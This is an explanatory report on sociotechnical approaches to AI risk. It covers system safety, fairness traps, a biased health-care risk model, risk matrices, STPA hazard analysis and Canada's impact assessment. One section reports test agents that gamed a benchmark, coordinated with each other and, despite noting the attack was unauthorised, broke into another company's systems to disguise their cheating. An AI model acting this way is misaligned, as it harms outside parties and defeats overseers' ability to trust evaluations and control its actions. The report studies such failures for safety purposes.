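# Sociotechnical approaches to AI risk: how assessment, testing, governance, regulation and consultation work together

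## What a sociotechnical approach to AI risk is

A sociotechnical approach to AI risk treats the harm an AI system can do as a product of the technology and the people, organisations, procedures and rules around it. People who take this approach examine how accurate the software is, how staff read its output, who answers for its mistakes and what the law requires. They expect that fixing the software alone will often leave the harm in place. The idea predates AI and began in studies of British coal mines around 1950. It developed separately in missile and aircraft engineering, and entered machine learning research partly through work on fairness in the late 2010s.

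### Basic terms

Suppose a supermarket buys software to sort job applications. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Here, it takes the text of an application and returns a score from 0 to 100. The AI system is everything the supermarket runs, including the model (there may be several), the data, the screen that lists applicants by score, the recruiters who read the list, and a rule that recruiters need not open applications scoring below 60. The firm that developed the software is the provider, and the supermarket is the deployer. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, including the applicants, who never use it.

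Suppose the model gives low scores to people with employment gaps because the supermarket's recruiters seldom hired them in the past. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here the hazard is the low scores combined with the rule about 60. Without the rule, a recruiter might open the application and see that the applicant spent two years looking after a parent. Harm is a negative effect that has actually happened, such as a capable applicant losing the chance of an interview.

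Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants are capable people with an employment gap, and 20 of those 50 score below 60, the harm reaches 2 per cent of all applicants but 40 per cent of that group, which an average over all applicants would hide. Severity depends partly on things outside the model. The same scoring error does fairly little harm to an applicant who can try another shop down the road, but may end the job prospects of one who lives where every large employer uses the same software.

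A mitigation is any measure, technical or organisational, that aims to make a harm less likely or less severe. The provider could retrain the model so that gaps no longer lower the score. The supermarket could leave the model unchanged and have recruiters read a random sample of the applications below 60, or let applicants ask for a second look.

### From coal mines to computers

In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations began to study Britain's newly nationalised coal industry. Eric Trist, one of the researchers, later wrote in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity had not risen in step with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent and many men were leaving for factory jobs. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. The "longwall" method, in which large teams worked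 a long stretch of coal face with machines, split this work into single tasks, assigned one man to each and left supervisors to coordinate them.

Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, examined how this arrangement affected the men who worked under it. Ken Bamforth, a former miner, had also come across a seam in a South Yorkshire colliery, the Haighmoor, where miners had instead revived the old group working with newer equipment. They exchanged tasks and shifts with little supervision, and Trist recalled low absence, few accidents and high output. The divisional coal board, which was trying to tighten managerial control, refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the seam in the paper.

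Trist, Higgin and colleagues later produced firmer numbers from the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, they compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. One face had 38 men in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men shared all the tasks and divided their earnings equally. After adjustment for differences in the seam and the haulage, the first face worked at 78 per cent of its estimated potential and the second at 95 per cent. Men missed 20.0 per cent of shifts on the first and 8.2 per cent on the second.

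The researchers also identified how the divided organisation reduced output. Each group was paid for its own task and had no reason to care about the next one. The men who shovelled coal on to the conveyor left 11 per cent of it behind on average, and management then paid the following group extra to clear it. Work that one group created for another took up a quarter of all time at the face. The study compared only one face of each kind, so it can support the direction of the effect but hardly its size, as the researchers acknowledged. The more successful team had also selected its own members, which may account for some of the difference.

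Trist's colleague Fred Emery later named the resulting design principle "joint optimization". The principle is that designers should fit the technical and social sides of work to each other, because optimizing either alone makes the whole worse. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, traced how the principle was used when introducing computer systems, and contrasted the agreements that workers and managers reached in the 1960s and 1970s with the harsher economic climate of the next two decades. These early projects mostly involved employees and aimed for output and decent work. AI systems also affect people who neither operate nor choose them, such as job applicants and criminal defendants.

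### System safety and the abstraction traps

American military engineers independently met a related problem during the missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Their standard safety methods missed faults in the way components interacted, and investigators traced a large share of early aerospace accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. This work led to the discipline of system safety, whose best-known modern statement is *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. Equipment, operators, managers and regulators together enforce limits on behaviour, which she calls constraints. In the supermarket, a constraint might be that no capable person's application goes unread because of an employment gap. The analyst then asks which part of the system enforces that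 constraint, and may find that none does.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these lessons to AI systems, which it defines as consisting of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. It adopts Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst surrounding conditions. This is narrower than the definition above, so that designers can identify states the system should never be in and try to rule them out. Because designers seldom control every condition that leads to an accident, Dobbe wants hazard analysis to shape both the system's design and the division of responsibility among institutions.

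Researchers have not settled how well Leveson's hazard analysis transfers to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to AI, points out that engineers developed it for technologies such as aeroplanes, where people agree on what is unsafe. A supermarket and its rejected applicants may not agree on what makes a score unfair. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists the usefulness of Leveson's approach for AI as an open question.

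Fairness researchers reached a similar position from inside computer science. Programmers learn to practise abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that this habit undermines attempts to build fair software, because fairness is a property of institutions such as employment and criminal justice. They described five traps, and their main example was the scores that help American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

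The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold. A developer may promise that, at certain score thresholds, the treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a stated percentage, but the promise can fail if judges follow the score only some of the time. The portability trap is moving a tool to a social setting where its assumptions no longer hold, which can happen even between two courts. The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of a contested idea. ProPublica journalists found the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while the company behind it called it fair because its accuracy was equal across them. Mathematics alone cannot settle which of the two measures matters. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people and values around it. A judge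 may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or come to weigh dangerousness above rehabilitation because the tool scores only dangerousness. The solutionism trap is the failure to see that the best answer may be something other than new technology, such as a policy of releasing people who face non-violent charges.

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to take the traps in reverse order, so that they first ask whether to build anything. Their argument rests on worked examples and earlier sociology of technology, and they do not measure how often each trap leads to harm. They concede that a designer who tried to include every person and institution would lose the benefits of abstraction, so they ask only that the boundary include at least one technical and one social element. Two competent teams could draw that boundary in different places and identify different hazards.

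### How loosely the word is used

Researchers do not agree on what "sociotechnical" covers. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared three fields that all claim to work where technology meets society, and found their ideas of the sociotechnical inconsistent. The main concern was human extinction in AI safety, inequality in fairness research, and physical accidents in the design of robots and vehicles that work around people. Leveson has also complained that the term is vague, and the slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* include her call for something more than "an empty term".

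A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, procedures and rules through which it has its effects. In this report, an approach to risk is sociotechnical only if it examines both the technology and its social setting and allows for changes to either. A model developer who mentions society in an introduction but adjusts only the model is not taking a sociotechnical approach, and neither is an ethics committee that never looks at how the system performs.

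### The working parts and the intended chain

In practice, the approach consists of several kinds of work. Official schemes, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, group these in their own ways.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessment | A description of the system, its purpose and the people it could affect | A written list of hazards and possible harms, with a judgement of each risk |
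| Testing | The listed hazards, and a model or working system to try them on | Measurements of how often, and under what conditions, things go wrong |
| Ethics frameworks and internal governance | Principles, assessments and test results | A named person with the duty to act, and decisions to change, delay or stop |
| Human oversight | The system's output and the facts of a case | A decision that a person has accepted, corrected or overruled |
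| Consultation | The experience and objections of affected people and other stakeholders | Corrections to the list of hazards, and sometimes to the purpose |
| Standards and law | Political decisions and technical agreement | Legal duties, and detailed ways of meeting them |
| Audit | Stated criteria, records and access to the system | An outsider's findings on whether the organisation met the criteria |

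In principle, these parts form a chain. At the supermarket, an impact assessment identifies the employment-gap hazard. This is a documented study, usually made before deployment, of whom a system could affect and how. Testers then measure the hazard. They can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the gap, or try red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. In field testing, they watch recruiters work through the ranked list as they normally would. Under the governance arrangements, the results go to a manager who has the authority to switch the software off. Consultation corrects mistakes that nobody at head office had noticed. For example, applicants might explain that the online form doesn't accept part-time jobs and so creates gaps that never existed.

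The law requires the supermarket to do all this even when it would rather save the money. Standards fill in the detail, and in the European Union, those who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. An auditor who had no part in making the system checks the work against stated criteria. Human oversight continues throughout, since a recruiter who opens an application can overrule a wrong score before the applicant loses the chance of an interview. The rule about 60 removes that protection from low scorers, because their applications may go unopened.

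The links depend on one another. Testers working from the assessment will measure the hazards it lists and may miss others. A manager who lacks the power to suspend the software can do little about a bad result. If the auditor confirms only that an assessment exists, the supermarket can complete every step and still reject the same people. This is called symbolic compliance, where an organisation carries out a required procedure without reducing the risk it was meant to reduce.

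## Why risk is located in the whole system, and who disagrees

Proponents of a sociotechnical approach argue that testing the model alone cannot show that an AI system is safe. This argument comes from safety engineering, where investigators have had to explain accidents in which no single part broke. Many AI developers and safety researchers agree that model tests are incomplete, but still think the model is the best place to intervene. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have strengthened the case for focusing on the model.

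### Safety as a property of interacting parts

Safety engineers describe safety as an emergent property, one that is simple to describe for a whole system but hard to express in terms of its parts. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes Leveson and a co-author, who write that such properties "arise from the interactions among the system components".

Suppose the model at the supermarket from the previous section wrongly scores 10 of every 100 capable applicants below 60. Suppose recruiters also wrongly reject 10 of every 100 capable applicants whose forms they read, and that the two kinds of error are independent. If the supermarket turned people away only when both the model and a recruiter rejected them, it would lose 1 capable applicant in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). When recruiters leave low-scoring applications unopened, either rejection is enough, and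 the supermarket loses 19 in 100 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The model and the recruiters are equally accurate in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

The figure of 1 in 100 also depends on the errors being independent. The model learned from the recruiters' past decisions, so it may well reject the same people they do, and the loss could then approach 10 in 100 even under the gentler rule. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the same mistake in industrial safety, where analysts multiply the small probabilities that individual components will fail, get a tiny number and ignore the risk.

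Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. A component test checks whether a part does what its specification requires under assumed conditions. Safety also requires showing that the specifications together rule out the accident under the conditions of actual use. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Investigators found no specific component that had failed, and the operators insisted that they had followed procedure. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to parts of the control rods and kept inadequate records of them. The paper also mentions design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored, so the parts may have worked as designed even though the design was unsound.

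Three other disasters in the paper show how organisations miss or discount a risk. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways, pilots did not learn of the differences, and fatal accidents followed. Operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine of the 1980s, discounted reports of incidents because they were too confident in the design, and several patients died. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below the rockets' designed range, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor.

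A rubber seal did fail on Challenger, because it lost its flexibility in the cold. That case therefore supports a weaker claim than Chernobyl does, namely that technical knowledge prevents accidents only if the organisation acts on it. The paper's disasters were also chosen because earlier research had found organisational causes in them, so they cannot show how often such causes matter more than technical ones.

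The paper concludes that, for AI, good scores on benchmarks (standard tests of a model) are necessary but cannot establish safety on their own. That conclusion follows from the argument, but it leaves open how much of the remaining risk lies outside the model in any given case.

### A health-care model that passed the obvious test

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

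The model used a year of insurance records, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Its developers used cost as a stand-in for illness, which seems reasonable because sicker people generally need more care.

The model worked as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who compared predicted with actual costs, even separately for each race, would have found little wrong. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it evaluated ten such products, including this one.

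The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill they were. Earlier research suggests several causes for the lower costs, including difficulty in reaching care, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system, but this study did not separate them.

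To estimate the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The standard accuracy test could not have found this fault, because it checked the model against spending, the same quantity the developers had wrongly chosen. Finding it required separate data on illness and a reason to suspect that spending did not reflect need.

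The repair, however, was a change to the model. The researchers trained new versions on the same kind of data, and Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

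Doctors had corrected much less. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked at random among people with similar scores. The difference was small enough to be chance. The case supports a sociotechnical diagnosis, but it also shows that changing the model can do far more than relying on the people who use it. The study measured who would receive help but did not follow patients to see whether the new target improved their health.

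### Reducing hazards and reducing harm

Some advocates of the whole-system view distinguish reducing a component hazard from reducing harm to people, which companies often treat as the same aim. A company can reduce a component hazard by training its model to refuse certain requests, but people may still come to harm if users turn to another model or get the same result without one. These advocates would therefore start from a harm, trace the people and technologies that contribute to it, and only then decide who should act.

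Efforts to prevent sexual images of real people from being made or shared without consent illustrate the method. Dataset makers can remove known images of abuse, which protects every model later trained on the data. Model developers can test whether their products generate new ones. In 2024, developers voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would safeguard their datasets and stress-test their models. Payment companies agreed to help detect and limit payments to businesses that trade in such images. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agreed to ban tools intended to make them, and Microsoft agreed to test removing reported images from its search results.

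The US Take It Down Act of 2025 targets people who knowingly publish such images, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to set up a process for removing them when a victim gives notice. Organisations such as StopNCII, which work directly with victims, keep databases that help companies recognise reported images. They can also judge what victims regard as abuse better than a model developer can.

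Each measure addresses a different part of the problem. Blocking an image generator from undressing people prevents some images from being made, but does nothing about a real photograph that a former partner posts online. A platform can remove both generated images and real photographs, but other people may already have seen them. The promises and laws show how many organisations can act, but not how much abuse each measure prevents, which a government would need to know if it had to choose among them.

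### The case for acting on the model

Those who favour acting on the model argue first that one change to it can take effect everywhere it is used. By industry estimates, health systems apply risk-prediction tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. A manufacturer that changes the tool's training target can improve the scores at every hospital that uses it. To get the same result by changing practice, each hospital would have to discover the problem and persuade its doctors to compensate for it. General-purpose language models have even more varied users, many of them small businesses with no one who could carry out a risk assessment.

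Another argument is that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model can give useful help with making a biological weapon, one malicious user among millions may be enough to cause a disaster. Developers can test for such capabilities before release, remove relevant material from the training data or restrict access. These steps matter most for models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), because anyone can run a copy outside the developer's control. However, a determined user can look for a different model that lacks these safeguards.

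The newest argument concerns agents. The supermarket's model affects applicants only through how recruiters use its scores, whereas an agent can run programs and reach computers belonging to people who have never heard of it. It may do this even when its user didn't ask it to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI concluded that, throughout a model's development, it needed stricter requirements on alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what people intend.

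OpenAI also promised better isolation of its tests, closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. So even a developer that puts great weight on the model does not propose to rely on it alone. The practical disagreement is over which changes prevent the most harm, and whether an organisation can keep control of a highly capable agent that is inclined to get round its restrictions.

### The system-safety reply

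*Unsafe at any AUC* classes alignment training, red teaming and output filters as technical measures that improve components. It argues that many of them rest on a confusion between safety and better performance, and that they shift responsibility to front-line developers or consumers. A failed test, for instance, protects nobody if managers release the product anyway. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, uses system safety to argue against the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks from advanced AI. The laboratory offers its methods as an alternative to the dominant "technocentric approaches".

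Dobbe and colleagues raise a more basic objection to alignment. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where an acceptable standard exists but the machine has not yet learned it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not settled on a standard. More data can reduce uncertainty, but resolving indeterminacy requires people to argue and decide, and developers to give them a way to object. For example, insurance records cannot settle whether a hospital should give extra care to its most expensive patients or its sickest.

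These replies are convincing against anyone who treats a benchmark score as proof of safety, but they are weaker as a reason to give the model low priority. Some standards are hardly in dispute, such as the rule that software under test should not break into another company's servers, and the difficulty is getting a model to follow them. *Unsafe at any AUC* also rejects questions about risk "from AI", or from hypothetical future inventions, arguing that they distract from how risk arises in particular systems. But an engineer who examines a whole system still has to ask what each part might do, and a part that can plan and act on its own may behave in ways not seen in any earlier disaster.

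### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared software store, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigators concluded that the agents had already found a way to cheat on the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic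 scorer worked so that they could make the cheating look legitimate.

The models were part of the cause. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The agents also adopted goals from one another. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but continued.

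Other causes lay in how OpenAI set up and supervised the test. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that those products' safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents also expected the scorer to check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

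There were also warnings. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes another alert on 27 June, after which the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after the main attack.

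A system-safety analyst would recognise this pattern from Challenger, where people with relevant knowledge could not stop the launch. The incident is a weaker example of an accident in which every component works as specified, because the agents did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent. Better isolation would probably have contained these agents, and agents that stopped when a task proved impossible would probably not have exploited the gaps in the isolation. Either change might have prevented the attack, so neither side can use the incident to dismiss the other's remedies.

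Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had hacked real systems during testing, which suggests that the problem goes beyond one company's management. Competing companies may well share testing habits, however, so these cases do not show how much of the cause is technical. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove such behaviour and how they arose from the conditions of training and deployment. Answering that question involves examining both the model and the organisation, because a company's decisions about what to reward in training shape how the model behaves.

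Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour in detail, but the account of the organisation's failures comes largely from OpenAI itself. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, states that it did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

### How far the research communities overlap

The dispute partly follows the division between AI ethics research, which includes work on fairness, and AI safety research. Ethics researchers have mostly studied systems already in use, while safety researchers have mostly studied the behaviour and capabilities of models. But the division is loose. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, found work on a wide range of risks and objected to the idea that the field is mainly about threats to human existence. It also called for more study of what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice.

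Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured the separation in 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined the ideas of both. By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Only 59 scored high enough on both scales to count as bridging the fields. Another 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without examining the disagreement, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

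The researchers checked the scores by rating 272 papers themselves. Their first ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings, so the later agreement is a less independent check. In the main figure, a specialised paper on, say, software errors counts as disengaged if it never discusses ethics, though its authors may have no quarrel with ethics researchers. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers at least mentioned the other field.

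Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to discuss the two fields' concerns side by side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that recent calls for a more sociotechnical approach to AI safety, including one by Curtis and colleagues in 2025, may explain this but have not yet led to much deeper integration. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, make benchmarks reliable and govern AI. They overlap most directly on whose values a model should follow, a common subject among the bridging papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

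## Risk and impact assessment

Organisations carry out a risk assessment to find a system's hazards and decide which to deal with first. In an impact assessment, they start with the people the system could affect and consider what it might do to them. The two overlap, and many official forms combine them.

### The usual steps and the risk formula

Most methods follow much the same sequence. An organisation sets the scope, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks, and later reviews the result. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the four middle steps as those of ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. The US risk management framework groups similar work under govern, map, measure and manage.

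At the supermarket from the earlier sections, setting the scope means deciding whether to examine only the scoring model or also the rule that recruiters need not open applications scoring below 60. To identify risks, staff list hazards such as low scores for people with employment gaps. They analyse each hazard by estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. They then evaluate the risk by comparing this estimate with what the company will accept. Treating the risk might mean retraining the model, reading a sample of low-scoring applications or giving up the software. Staff review the assessment when something changes, for instance when the provider supplies a new version. If they left the rule about scores below 60 out of the scope, they could miss the main hazard even if they did every later step carefully.

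The analysis usually relies on a simple formula:

risk = likelihood × severity

When severity is measured as the number of people harmed, multiplying it by likelihood gives the expected number harmed. For example, a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting 200 applicants gives an expected 20 wrongful rejections. The formula works only when the harms are of the same kind, since a lost interview and a lost home should not be added together. It also gives the same result for certain harm to 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of harm to 1,000, although a company might reasonably worry more about the second.

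### How a risk matrix can misrank

Many organisations lack exact figures for a risk's likelihood and severity, so they sort each into bands and look up the risk's priority in a table called a risk matrix. For example, a matrix might score each band 1, 2 or 3 and multiply the two scores to get the priority.

| Likelihood | Under 100 people harmed | 100 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
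| 10% to 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Under 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a fault in the supermarket's online form has an 11 per cent chance of harming 110 applicants, and a scoring error has a 9 per cent chance of harming 900. The matrix gives the form fault a 4 and the scoring error a 2, so the company deals with the form first. But the expected number of people harmed is 12.1 for the form fault and 81 for the scoring error, nearly seven times as many. The matrix reverses the order because it puts 9 and 11 per cent in different bands, but 110 and 900 people in the same one.

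*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed the mathematics of such tables and found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. They can also give the same rating to very different risks. In the table above, a 50 per cent chance of harming 1,000 people is rated 4, the same as the form fault, although its expected harm is about 40 times as great.

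Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that rarer events do more damage. If every pair of risks a company faced looked like the form fault and the scoring error, the matrix would rank every pair wrongly, and ranking them at random would do better. Different users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they must judge which band an uncertain harm belongs in. Cox advised organisations to use matrices cautiously and clearly explain the judgements behind each rating, but did not tell them to stop using matrices.

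*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions in place of bands. Nobody knows the true probability of most AI failures, so a number may only make a guess look precise, but using a range partly addresses this problem. If the supermarket thinks the chance of the scoring error is between 3 and 20 per cent, the expected harm is between 27 and 180 people. If it puts the chance of the form fault between 5 and 20 per cent, the expected harm is between 5.5 and 22. The scoring error has the higher expected harm anywhere within these ranges, so the company can put it first without better estimates.

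### Finding hazards with STPA

Scoring helps only with hazards that somebody has already listed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on system safety, is a method for finding hazards. It treats accidents as failures of control. Control here means anything that keeps behaviour within limits, from a computer command to a manager's instruction. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method's four stages and reports that engineers use it in aviation, rail and car-making.

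Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable and the hazards that could lead to them, then invert each hazard to get a constraint. Next they draw the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. Then they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. They check four possibilities for each command: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

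A hypothetical hospital uses software to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal without treatment. Every 15 minutes, a model calculates a score for each patient from their records. If the score passes a threshold set by a hospital committee, the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The nurse checks the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether to order antibiotics.

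The losses include death or lasting injury from sepsis treated too late, and harm from antibiotics that a patient did not need. The hazard that leads to late treatment is a patient with signs of sepsis going unexamined for more than an hour, so the constraint is that staff must examine every such patient within the hour. In the control structure, the committee controls the software through the threshold, the software prompts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor and the doctor treats the patient. The patient's measurements feed back to the software. The committee should also learn how nurses respond to alerts, but the hospital's map has no arrow from the nurses to the committee.

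The analyst then takes the command "send an alert" and goes through the four possibilities.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software sends no alert for a patient who has sepsis |
| Given when it does harm | The software sends an alert for a patient without sepsis, and the nurse leaves someone sicker |
| Wrong time or order | The alert arrives after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics |
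| Wrong duration | The alert vanishes from the phone at the end of a shift, before anyone has responded |

The same questions apply to people. The doctor may order antibiotics too late or stop them too soon. The committee may raise the threshold to reduce complaints about false alerts without checking how many patients the higher threshold would miss.

In one possible loss scenario for the late alert, the model was trained on records in which patients with sepsis nearly always had a blood test that doctors order when they suspect an infection. The model learned to give high scores to patients who had that test, so it tends to raise the alarm once a doctor is already worried. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the software sends alerts for 50 of them, but 20 of those alerts arrive after treatment has started. An evaluation that counts any alert during a patient's stay would show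 that the software found 50 of the 70, even though it gave useful warning for only 30.

In another scenario, the software also flags 200 patients who don't have sepsis, so only one alert in five is right. Nurses start to dismiss alerts quickly, and one dismisses a correct alert. The committee never finds out, because nobody reports dismissals to it. The software may have worked as specified, and the nurse and the committee may have followed their instructions. The analyst can use these scenarios to write two requirements that a test of the model's accuracy would not have produced. Testers must count only the alerts that come before treatment, and the committee must receive a weekly report on dismissed alerts.

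### What STPA has added for AI

Mylius noted in September 2025 that the largest AI developers' published safety frameworks described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to one published plan for restraining an AI agent that its developer does not trust, and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured discussion may miss. More practical evidence comes from a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months and identified defects in an ordinary software service. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the start. The study shows that STPA can find real faults with modest effort, but Google's judgement was made in hindsight and concerned reliability, so it does not show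 how often STPA would prevent harm from an AI system.

Recent studies apply the method to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI the system-safety point that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the hazard that a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual abilities. If they do not, a further constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle. A test of dangerous capabilities might reveal that a model has become more able, but would not by itself make anyone responsible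 for noticing that the safeguards had fallen behind.

In these studies, STPA mostly supplements other methods. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), about an AI aid for operators handling gas leaks, says STPA complements traditional hazard analysis by capturing interactions between equipment, people and working procedures.

The method also depends on the losses that analysts choose to list. *E-LENS* (2025), which adapts STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, lists loss of fairness alongside loss of assets or reputation. This brings unfair treatment into the analysis but does not settle what counts as unfair. The analysis is also laborious, because every command generates several possible unsafe actions, each of which can have several scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing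 of STPA* (2025) proposes that language models take over the repetitive parts of this work. That could save a lot of time, but a team that lets a model fill in the tables may lose some of the understanding it would have gained from arguing about them.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Safety engineers carry out STPA, but most public bodies assess AI with a simpler method, usually a questionnaire that officials fill in themselves. Since 2019, for example, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate a decision about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this requirement also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

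The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Officials express the score as a percentage of the maximum and use it to assign one of four levels. A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high) and above 75 is Level IV (very high).

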